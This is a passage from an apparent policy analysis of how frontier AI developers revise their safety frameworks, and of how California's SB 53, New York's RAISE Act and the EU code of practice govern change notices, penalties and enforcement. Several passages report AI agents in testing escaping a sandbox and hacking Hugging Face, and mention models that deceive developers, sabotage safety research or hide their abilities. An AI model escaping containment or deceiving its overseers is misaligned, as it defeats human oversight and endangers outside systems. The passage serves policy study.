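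None of these measures clearly required OpenAI to edit its legal framework. OpenAI had already written there that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in closed environments with limited access to the outside. That wording fits both the new, stronger isolation and the weaker isolation before it, so OpenAI could later relax some of the new measures without editing the framework or publishing a notice.

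OpenAI does plan to change its older document, the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in the framework, most of which dates back to 2023. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, but still linked to the April 2025 announcement of the framework. No revised version appears to have been published since.

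### What Anthropic removed and added in version 3.0

Anthropic used to introduce its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public pledge to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards made the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if Anthropic's safety work fell behind. Anthropic dropped the pledge wording on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote the policy as version 3.0.

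Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post on GovAI's research blog, compared the old and new policies. They found several other commitments that Anthropic had removed or weakened:

- Anthropic had planned to protect the weights of more capable models against theft by governments. It now only recommends this level of security for the industry as a whole.
- It used to specify safeguards for two levels of capability beyond its current models, and now does so for one.
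- It had promised an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job. It dropped both the promise and that threshold, keeping a single, higher threshold for automated research.
- It no longer lists nuclear and radiological weapons among the risks the policy covers, and it removed its references to cyber operations, which it had been assessing without making them a formal category.

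Anthropic kept its existing protections, including the filters and security controls it introduced in May 2025. It also added a risk category for models that could sabotage the work of the organizations using them.

The main additions are disclosure requirements. Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. If it believes AI companies are together creating a high level of risk, and it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that competitors' models are dangerous too, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers can't judge its conclusions.

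Anthropic also has to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for improving its safeguards. It describes these as public goals rather than "hard commitments", and can change them without amending the policy. It changed them in April, after completing two. One was to launch ambitious research projects on security, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals for those projects. Past roadmaps stay online, so readers can check whether later goals are easier than earlier ones.

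Anthropic still makes two promises to delay development, but both depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor at that level has strong safeguards and its own are worse. Neither promise applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is arguably the most likely situation.

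### Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite

Anthropic gave three reasons on the day it published the new policy. Tests had proved too ambiguous to show clearly when a model had crossed a danger threshold. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Some safeguards Anthropic expected to need for future models might be impossible for a company to achieve alone. For example, it cited research from the think tank RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

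Anthropic also argues in the policy itself that if one developer pauses while others go ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies will set the pace and the cautious one will lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

Williams and Freund were mostly negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They worry that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their policies without adding any transparency. But they point out that the old promise was conditional, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent protections. They think it is better to admit that a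 commitment is unrealistic than to leave it in place and not follow it.

That is a fair defense of announcing the change, but it doesn't show that the change was right. If a company drops a promise before it becomes hard to keep, the company never has to find out whether it would have kept it.

On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it removed that threshold. Anthropic had a respectable reason, since it had found its own tests too subjective to rely on, and it had already published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work. Still, it dropped the requirement when it was becoming less able to show with confidence that the requirement didn't apply.

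### Four more versions by July

Some of the later changes made the policy stricter. In April, Anthropic gave its independent Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of any Risk Report and to approve or reject the reviewers. In July, it required itself to disclose the existence of every redaction in a public report.

Other changes dealt with the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic has now defined three times:

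1. In February, a model crossed the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".
2. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. This is a higher bar, because researchers who work twice as fast don't necessarily make discoveries twice as fast.
3. In July, Anthropic addressed a case in which AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been, but other factors slow it down, so that the overall rate stays constant or falls. It decided that this would not count.

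Both later revisions rejected a reading that would have made the threshold easier to reach. Anthropic's explanation is coherent. It wants the threshold to catch the start of a runaway process in which AI systems speed up their own development, rather than steady progress. It also counts the threshold as crossed if its models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost.

This definition matters because the policy's mandatory outside reviews and its remaining promises to delay development apply only to models past this threshold. Each revision looks like a technical clarification, but together they noticeably narrow when those promises apply. This is why a developer should judge small edits to a framework together.

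Anthropic also seems to have made an unannounced change to its rule for announcing changes. In 2025 it promised to update the public policy before any change took effect. In the July 2026 version, it promises publication "prior to or on its effective date". Neither the February announcement nor any later changelog entry mentions the difference. The edit is nearly harmless, because the old rule already allowed Anthropic to publish a change just an hour before it took effect.

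### How good the explanations are

Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 is much longer and franker than anything SB 53 would require. The company admits that parts of its original plan failed and explains why. It also describes rejecting an easier option of keeping the old structure and defining the future safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply.

Even so, the announcement doesn't contain the word "pause". Williams and Freund quote Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, as saying that the biggest change in version 3.0 is the move away from implied commitments to pause. Readers of the announcement have to infer this from a passage about separating the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic states more clearly in the policy itself that it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

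The announcement also doesn't mention that Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removal in the policy itself. They speculate that Anthropic may have decided these risks were unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic published redlines with versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but its list of versions has none for 3.0. A redline would have been hard to read because version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, but a plain list of the dropped commitments would have been clear.

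Anthropic described the April changes as slightly less significant on its website than in the changelog attached to the policy. On the website, it listed two minor updates and some style edits, and wrote that neither update significantly changed the substance of the policy. In the changelog, it listed a third change, about how it uses internal feedback on Risk Reports, and acknowledged that the new research threshold involved "some substantive changes".

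The least detailed explanation is from May, when Anthropic wrote that it had revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". A reader can't tell from this whether the new threshold is easier or harder to reach, or what was wrong with the old one. The redline shows the new wording but not why Anthropic changed it.

One of the July explanations is a better model for a change notice, though it is only two sentences long. Anthropic used to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular security clearance, and it now has to share them with at least 200 employees. In the explanation, Anthropic states both rules and says it made the change because some information is important to assessing risk but too sensitive to circulate throughout a growing company.

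Anthropic did not address the effect on oversight, though it could have done so in one more sentence. It relies partly on employees who have seen the full report to object if the public version hides too much, and an objection is less likely with fewer such readers. Two hundred people may well be enough.

These examples suggest that a short entry with the old rule, the new rule and the reason for the change can be more useful than a long essay in which readers have to work out what the company no longer promises.

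### Whether the rule covers a voluntary policy

If Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had been its legal framework, version 3.0 would certainly have been a material modification, and Anthropic would have published its justification 30 days before the deadline. But Anthropic has a separate legal framework, so it is less clear whether it had to give notice. This matters for other developers too, because any of them could put its boldest promises in a voluntary policy and keep its legal framework general.

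The wording of SB 53 favors the companies. The law requires a developer to publish "a frontier AI framework" and to give notice when it modifies "its" framework, which suggests a single document that the developer has adopted to comply with the law. Both companies have clearly named theirs. Anthropic repeated in a July statement of its voluntary commitments that its compliance framework serves SB 53 and that the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

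The two documents also cover different topics. In its voluntary policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, for threats such as human extinction, and refers readers to its compliance documents for statutory definitions. Its compliance framework covers hacking and nuclear weapons, which the voluntary policy no longer does. The voluntary policy probably wouldn't meet the legal requirements for a framework, because Anthropic didn't design it to address every topic on the state's list.

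There is also a practical argument against counting a voluntary policy as a framework. Breaking any promise in the policy could then lead to a penalty, so companies' lawyers would advise them to promise only what the law requires. OpenAI says it uses its Preparedness Framework partly for practices that go beyond legal requirements, and the public would know less about those practices if it stopped writing them down.

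The argument that the law applies to voluntary policies starts with its definition of a framework, which covers documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. The definition includes no conditions on the title or number of documents, or on whether the developer wrote them to comply with a law. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks", which is close to the statutory wording. Anthropic also says the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements".

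The law's purpose supports the same conclusion. When the legislature found that developers' published frameworks were inconsistent and incomplete, it was describing voluntary policies, because no other kind existed. Journalists and researchers still read those policies most closely. It would be strange if a developer could exempt them from the rule by writing a second document.

The companies probably have the better reading of the text. SB 53 applies the duty to comply and the duty to give notice to the same framework, and it seems unlikely that the legislature meant to make every voluntary safety promise enforceable. A court would more likely accept the document that a developer names, as long as it covers the ten topics.

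A developer can still bring a voluntary policy into its legal framework by relying on it there. OpenAI seems to have done this to some extent. It writes that its two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices", and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it governs model releases. Internal governance is one of the ten required topics. If OpenAI rewrites that appendix, an attorney general could reasonably argue that it has modified its legal framework too. OpenAI could reply that the reference only points to further reading, but publishing a notice would be more cautious.

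A change to a developer's voluntary policy can also force a change to its legally required framework. If Anthropic's compliance framework had repeated one of the promises the company dropped in February, Anthropic would have had to keep that promise or amend the compliance framework too. If it had amended the framework on the day it dropped the promise, its change notice would have been due by 26 March.

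No later version of the compliance framework is publicly known, but Anthropic may still have changed it. Anthropic plausibly had no need to, because in February it kept its existing safeguards and mainly changed its plans for future models, which the compliance framework may never have mentioned. Outsiders will find this hard to check, especially if, as one early reader complained, Anthropic posted the framework in a viewer that made it difficult to copy or download.

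SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers voluntary policies more directly, because it applies to a developer's public statements about managing catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. A company that secretly stopped following its voluntary policy but left it online could violate the ban. But the ban doesn't require a company to explain a change, and replacing the old text with an accurate new version doesn't mislead anyone.

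When Anthropic announced its compliance framework in December 2025, it wrote that SB 53 ensures "these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". In context, the commitments were practices such as publishing a framework and reporting on new models. Anthropic's promise to hold back dangerous models was in a separate document, and the company gave it up ten weeks later. It did this publicly, but probably because of its own rules and habits, which were older than SB 53.

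A legislature could close this gap without discouraging voluntary promises. It could extend the duty to give notice, but not the duty to comply, to any policy on catastrophic risk that a large frontier developer publishes. A developer could then break or withdraw a voluntary promise without penalty, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. Until then, a developer could state in its legal framework which parts of its voluntary policy, if any, the framework includes.

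## Whether an unpublished change would be noticed and penalized

A developer that makes a material modification may be tempted not to publish it. The case that the state rules deter this has four premises:

1. The developer recognizes that the change is material.
2. It expects someone to notice if it doesn't publish the change.
3. It expects the attorney general to act once someone notices.
4. It expects the penalty to cost more than it gains by keeping quiet.

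If all four are true, even a purely self-interested developer will publish. But each one the developer doubts lowers the penalty it expects. As an invented example, suppose a developer thinks it has a one-in-two chance of being noticed, and that the attorney general would then have a one-in-five chance of suing and winning. A $1 million penalty would then have an expected cost of only $100,000.

### Recognizing a material change

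A penalty has little effect on a developer that sincerely believes it has nothing to report. The people who judge whether an edit is material often wrote it. They know what they meant by the old wording, so a narrower promise can look to them like a clarification. In April 2026, Anthropic described one revision of its voluntary policy as insignificant on its website but partly substantive in its changelog, even though it was trying to disclose the change.

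An honest mistake about whether a change is material is still a violation, so a cautious legal department will publish when in doubt. The assumption that an unpublished change would be noticed and penalized is safe for a complete rewrite, which is clearly material, but much weaker for an edited footnote or a change from "will" to "may".

### How outsiders compare versions

To find an unannounced edit, an outsider needs copies of the framework from before and after the change. A program can then mark every word that differs, and someone who knows the policy can judge which changes matter.

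Old copies come from several places. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, runs a dashboard called Watchtower, which Gallagher says tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. Web archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keep dated copies of public pages. Automated services such as ConductAtlas revisit companies' documents and flag new wording.

Outsiders are less likely to notice a silent edit than a change in a newly announced version, because an announcement prompts people to read the framework. Steven Adler found OpenAI's unlisted change to its fine-tuning promise within a day in April 2025, but OpenAI had just published the new framework and invited people to read it.

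Some ways of publishing a framework also make versions harder to compare. An early reader complained that Anthropic had posted its compliance framework in a viewer that hindered copying and downloading. Archives often fail to save documents that load inside such a viewer or sit behind a login. A tracker can also monitor the wrong document. ConductAtlas may be doing this with OpenAI's legal framework, since it seems to track the web page and not the PDF.

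Even good archived copies of a framework may not show exactly when it changed. If an archive has one copy from 1 March and a different one from 10 June, the change could have happened on any day in between. An outsider can be sure the notice is late only after 10 July, 30 days after the last possible date. If the developer publishes a notice by then, only its internal records will show whether it met the deadline.

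Comparing versions of a framework won't reveal when a company changes its practice but not the text. Such a change doesn't require a change notice, though it may breach the framework. Gallagher describes a possible case at Google, whose framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for its Gemini 3 model. The mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

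The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this model all along, which is plausible but not proven. Outsiders became suspicious only because a public score had more than doubled, and a change such as halving the time a company gives its biosecurity testers would not affect any score.

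### What employees can report

Employees can see what outsiders can't, including the date on which their managers told them to follow a new rule. California's SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against some of them, called "covered employees," for reporting a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the law but doesn't have to show that the violation endangers anyone, so a report of an unpublished change to a framework qualifies.

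The protection is fairly strong for those it covers. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send the employee who made the report monthly updates on any investigation, and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. Under the law, a report that accuses an officer or director, for example of approving an unpublished change, is withheld from that person.

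SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", but the people who know most about a change to a framework may instead be lawyers or policy staff. California's general whistleblower law still protects them, though lawyers also owe their client confidentiality. SB 53 doesn't protect employees for telling a journalist, so an employee who takes the safest route will tell only the company or the government.

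The public won't learn much directly from these whistleblower reports, because they are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the attorney general must summarize them every year for the legislature and the governor, but only in anonymized and aggregated form. New York offers the public less information, because the New York State Assembly's bill has no whistleblower section.

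Whistleblowers make it much riskier to hide a change that many employees have to follow. They add less risk when a few executives loosen a commitment but don't yet act on the change, since nobody else's work is affected.

### What the penalty lists cover

SB 53 doesn't attach a penalty to every duty it creates. Section 22757.15 lists four things for which a large frontier developer can be fined:

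- failing to publish or transmit "a compliant document" that the law requires;
- making a false or misleading statement that the law bans;
- failing to report a critical safety incident;
- failing to comply with its own framework.

Section 1427 of the RAISE Act has the same four items. A missing change notice falls under the first item, because the developer must publish both the modified framework and the justification. The annual review is on neither list. It produces no document unless the developer updates the framework, so a developer that skips the review has not failed to publish anything.

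A developer that skips its annual review could still be fined if its own framework promises one. Meta commits in its framework to a review at least annually, and OpenAI commits to an assessment every 12 months, so either company would breach its framework by skipping one. xAI promises to review its framework only "periodically", so it could miss the statutory deadline without clearly breaking that promise, which lowers its risk of a fine.

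An attorney general could argue that a framework nobody has reviewed for two years is no longer a "compliant document". That reading is strained, since the phrase more naturally describes the document's contents. California's Unfair Competition Law may be a better basis for a claim, because it bans unlawful business practices in general and SB 53 expressly leaves other legal remedies in place.

The table applies the two lists to conduct that a silent edit might involve.

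| What the developer does | Can it be fined? |
|---|---|
| Makes a material modification and publishes nothing | Yes |
| Publishes the modified framework without a justification | Yes |
| Publishes both documents two weeks late | Probably, but it could argue that it did publish them |
| Skips the annual review | Only if its framework promises one |
| Skips an entry in a changelog that its framework promises to keep | Yes, for breaching its framework |
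| Denies having made a change that it knows it made | Yes, if the denial is material |

The fifth row matters for OpenAI, which has promised in its legal framework to record material updates in a changelog and publish them within 30 days. If it made a material change without disclosing it, it would fail to publish a required document and also breach its framework. The attorney general could seek a penalty for each.

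Neither statute explains how to count violations over time. New York's bill fines a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file a separate statement about its ownership and contacts, so its drafters could have set a daily fine for framework violations too, but they didn't. A court would probably treat a notice that is a year late as one violation, the same as one that is a week late. A developer that has missed the deadline would then face no larger fine for staying silent, while publishing late would draw attention to the violation.

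### False statements about compliance

SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements doesn't directly cover a silent edit, because the edit is not itself a statement. But it can be hard for a developer to keep an edit silent without saying something false. It might leave an old "last updated" date on the new text, publish a changelog that it calls complete but that omits the edit, or assure a journalist that its safety commitments haven't changed.

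Each of these could be a separate violation if the hidden change is important enough to make the statement materially misleading. A more careful developer can avoid the ban by saying less. For example, it is hard to call a changelog false for leaving something out if, like OpenAI's in 2025, it doesn't claim to be complete.

The ban's good-faith exception covers a statement only if it was both honest and reasonable. Suppose a press officer who was never told about an edit denies that the framework has changed. The officer spoke in good faith, but the company may have acted unreasonably by issuing the denial without checking its version history. The statute also doesn't specify whose good faith counts when one employee made the edit and another made the statement.

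The good-faith exception protects a company much better in a dispute over what its framework means. If the wording supports two readings, a company that picks the convenient one can say that it honestly and reasonably believed it was complying. If a court preferred the other reading, the company would still face a penalty for breaching the framework, because the exception doesn't cover that violation.

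### The allegation against OpenAI

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaching its Preparedness Framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the framework's "high" category for cybersecurity risk (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

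OpenAI argued that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such autonomy in its tests, and that its internal experts agreed. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this ability, so it relied on substitutes.

The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't rule out this autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also said OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the documents weren't ambiguous, and Gallagher reports that Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz held the same view. The critics' reading is better because the framework doesn't make the safeguards themselves conditional on autonomy.

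OpenAI put its clarification in the safety report it released with the model, not in the framework. This matters for the change-notice rule because adding the autonomy condition to the framework before the release would have narrowed the cases in which OpenAI had to apply a safeguard, and an informed reader would have wanted to know. By explaining its reading in the report instead, OpenAI got much the same practical result without modifying the framework.

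The disputed wording apparently still stands. OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, but no new version seems to have appeared. If the rewrite adds the condition, the change would be more than a clarification, though OpenAI may call it one, because it would settle in OpenAI's favor a dispute about what the company had promised. Even then, OpenAI may not owe a notice, since in May it named a different document as its legal framework.

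The attorney general has announced no action over the allegation. A representative told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's AI transparency and safety laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Ten months later, there is still no ruling on which reading was right. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies.

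### What the attorney general has done

No state is publicly known to have enforced the change-notice rule. Only California could have, because New York and Illinois don't yet require developers to have frameworks. There is also no known case of a developer failing to give a notice that was clearly required, so the lack of enforcement doesn't show that California would ignore such a failure.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has shown that he is willing to investigate a large developer. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and hacked Hugging Face. By the end of September, Bonta had opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed the company, and his office said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws more broadly (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative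 Subpoena*, 2026). Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*, quotes him as "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to "comply with its own internal policies". These accusations closely resemble two items on SB 53's penalty list, but the complaint's first page instead cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53.

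One likely reason is that SB 53 didn't fit the facts well. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Politico report that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. The older laws also offer remedies that SB 53 doesn't mention. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Bonta wants money and a court order to stop OpenAI's risky activities.

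The suit also suggests that it is hard to get information out of a developer. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An OpenAI spokesman told Barmann the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified.

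A missing change notice should be easier to investigate than a hack. The attorney general could ask for every version of the framework and the date the company approved each one, and the company would struggle to call such a short list burdensome. But the attorney general would need a reason to ask. An office that has to choose between cases will usually prefer one with a victim, and an unpublished edit may not have harmed anyone yet.

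A violation of the change-notice rule is most likely to reach a court as an extra charge in a larger case. If a model causes serious harm, investigators will want to know which version of the framework applied that day, and they may find that the company had loosened it without publishing the change. Developers therefore have some reason to publish changes to their most important safeguards, but less reason to publish changes that seem unlikely to matter in a lawsuit.

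Private groups can't easily enforce the change-notice rules themselves. Only the attorney general can recover SB 53's penalties, and New York rules out private lawsuits under its act. Four nonprofits have tried using a different law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks a California court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. If courts allow suits of this kind, an outsider could try to cite a missing change notice as an unlawful practice. But private plaintiffs under that law generally have to show that they lost money or property, and an unpublished change to a framework would rarely cause such a loss.

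### Whether the penalty outweighs the gain

California's maximum of $1 million per violation is tiny for the largest developers. Gallagher reported in early 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was approaching a rate of $20 billion a year and that OpenAI was valued at $730 billion. At $20 billion a year, a company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Even if all three states eventually fined a developer the maximum for a first violation over the same missing notice, the total would be $3 million.

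A developer can lawfully drop an expensive safeguard, publish a short justification and keep all of the savings. Not publishing the change only spares it the criticism that a notice would attract, so the penalty needs to outweigh just the value of avoiding that criticism. Critics of SB 53 often compare the penalty with the value of the change itself, which exaggerates the problem for the change-notice rule.

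Developers often gain little by hiding a change. In February 2026, Anthropic publicly gave up its pledge to hold back dangerous models, and it went on releasing models. A developer caught hiding a change will probably face worse criticism than if it had published the change, along with legal costs and demands for its internal records. For most changes, publishing is the better choice even if the chance of a fine is low.

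Keeping a change unpublished for a month could be worth far more than $1 million to a company that is about to release a model, or that is under investigation for an accident involving the safeguard it wants to loosen. The penalty is therefore least likely to deter companies from hiding the changes that outsiders most need to hear about.

Companies may follow the rule more out of office routine than fear of a fine. Large companies have compliance staff who keep lists of legal deadlines, and they will usually meet one that is easy to meet. OpenAI wrote the 30-day deadline into its own framework, although SB 53 would have applied anyway. This routine works well for changes that go through the legal department, but it won't catch an edit that nobody sends there or one that executives have decided to call minor.

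A daily penalty would strengthen the rule without requiring larger initial fines. The total would grow for as long as a developer hid a change, so a developer that missed the deadline would still have a reason to publish quickly. New York's penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing ownership statement could serve as a model, though the amount would have to be much higher to matter to these companies.

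## Stricter rules for changing a safety plan

Suppose a developer's framework requires two employees to approve every request to copy the weights of an unreleased model. Researchers find this slow, so on 1 March the company's officers reduce the requirement to one approval, effective that day. Under the state laws, the developer has to publish the new text and a reason for the change, probably by 31 March. It doesn't need anyone's consent, and if it decides that the change isn't material, it may publish nothing.

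Other rules would be stricter about the same change. The European Union's code of practice calls for companies to explain every edit and promptly send the regulator a copy. Illinois will require a yearly audit, and New York can write its own rules. American nuclear plants need permission before they weaken their emergency plans.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for models that carry "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state laws' threshold. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code, published in July 2025, as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with these duties. The safety and security chapter, one of three, covers the extra duties in Article 55.

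Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary code. A company that doesn't follow the code has to demonstrate compliance "through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as its safety chapter notes (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

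The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list.

Signatories to the code must write a framework much like the one the state laws require, but it must also cover risks those laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs or behavior. A signatory that weakened its safeguards against manipulation would have to record the change under the code, but probably wouldn't have to issue a change notice in California.

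The code calls its version of the annual review a "Framework assessment". A signatory must carry one out within 12 months of placing a model on the market and every 12 months after that. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is no longer adequate, or that it is no longer following it. The code gives three examples of such grounds:

- the company is about to change how it develops models in a way that could make the risks unacceptable;
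- a serious incident or near miss, involving its own model or a similar one, suggests that the risks are already unacceptable;
- the risks have changed materially, for instance because a safeguard has become less effective or a model more capable.

Unlike state laws such as California's, the code also specifies what an assessment must contain. The company has to judge whether its framework suits its current models and those it expects to have over the next 12 months. It also has to identify every time it failed to follow the framework since the last assessment, explain why, and plan how to fix any problem likely to recur.

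The code doesn't require a company to send anyone an assessment that leads to no update, so no one outside the company may see it. But signatories must record their key risk-management decisions and show them on request to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models. The AI Office can therefore find out whether an assessment took place, which outsiders in California can't.

### How the code handles a change

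A signatory must include a changelog with "any update" to its framework, describing how and why the framework changed, with a version number and a date. Because the rule isn't limited to "material" changes, even a corrected typo must be logged. This makes the code stricter than the SEC's rule on codes of ethics, which exempts trivial edits. OpenAI's April 2025 change log omitted the narrowed promise on fine-tuned models, so it would probably have fallen short of this standard.

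The company must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of the update being "confirmed". The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, says an update is confirmed when it has received the approvals that the company's own procedures require. The five days therefore start at internal approval, whereas the state laws leave the starting point unclear. In the example, the AI Office would have the new version by Monday 8 March, even if the developer thought the change was unimportant.

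The code also limits what the developer can change. Each signatory must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders, and its security measures must meet that goal. If it departs from the measures listed in the code's appendix, its alternatives must achieve the same objectives. The developer might argue that one approval plus automatic monitoring of every copy protects the weights as well as two approvals did. Without such an argument, the loosened rule may breach the code even if the changelog is perfect. These security rules don't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

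The AI Office doesn't have to approve the change, so staff could start working under the new rule on 1 March, a week before the regulator hears about it. But the AI Office can later object to the change itself, because the code requires frameworks to be "at least state-of-the-art" and to keep risks acceptable. California's attorney general can object to a missing notice but not to a bad change, which is a bigger difference between the two systems than the shorter deadline.

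The public may learn less under the code than in California. Signatories publish only a summary of the framework and its updates, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards. A summary that mentions "strict controls on access to weights" would not change if the developer stopped requiring a second approval. The code doesn't clearly require the company to publish the changelog.

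A company covered by both systems therefore has to notify the European regulator quickly but has more time to inform the American public. The two disclosures provide little check on each other because EU confidentiality rules protect what companies send to the AI Office. If a developer claims it changed nothing important, California's attorney general may never see a changelog entry that contradicts the claim.

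The AI Office gained the power to enforce the code's underlying duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office isn't publicly known to have penalized anyone over a framework change, but the possible fines are much larger than in the states. Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million.

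### One document for both sets of rules

A developer can use one framework for both Europe and California. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template written as if by an imaginary developer, color-coded to show which passages come from the European code and which from SB 53. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with either and isn't a recommendation. Its update rules from the two sources are easy to combine, though, because the developer can usually adopt the stricter version of each rule.

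| Step | EU code | SB 53 | METR's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular review | Every 12 months, or sooner if adequacy or adherence is in doubt | At least once per year | Every 12 months, or sooner on the code's grounds |
| Record of changes | Changelog for any update | None | Changelog for any update |
| Copy for a regulator | Unredacted, within five business days | None | Unredacted, to the AI Office within five business days |
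| Publication | A summary, if necessary | Modified framework and justification within 30 days, if the change is material | Same as SB 53 |

One assessment can satisfy both sets of rules if the developer completes it by the earlier deadline. One explanation can also serve as both the changelog entry and the justification if it gives a reason. METR adds a safeguard against misuse of redactions, under which the developer shows all redacted text to an independent expert, who comments on whether the redactions are appropriate.

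The template shares one weakness with SB 53, which is that it sets a publication deadline only for material modifications. If the imaginary developer decided that dropping the second approval was immaterial, the AI Office would receive the new version but the public might not. A developer could avoid this by promising to publish every version.

METR's changelog is a good model for companies. When METR revised the template in August 2025 to match the final code, it listed what it had removed as plainly as what it had added. The entries are only a few words long, such as "Removed red-teaming" (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and "Reduced public transparency requirements", but they show readers which commitments were cut. METR also linked to a line-by-line comparison.

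### Illinois's yearly audit

The Illinois Act will require each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must check compliance with "the requirements of this Section", which include the annual review and change-notice rules.

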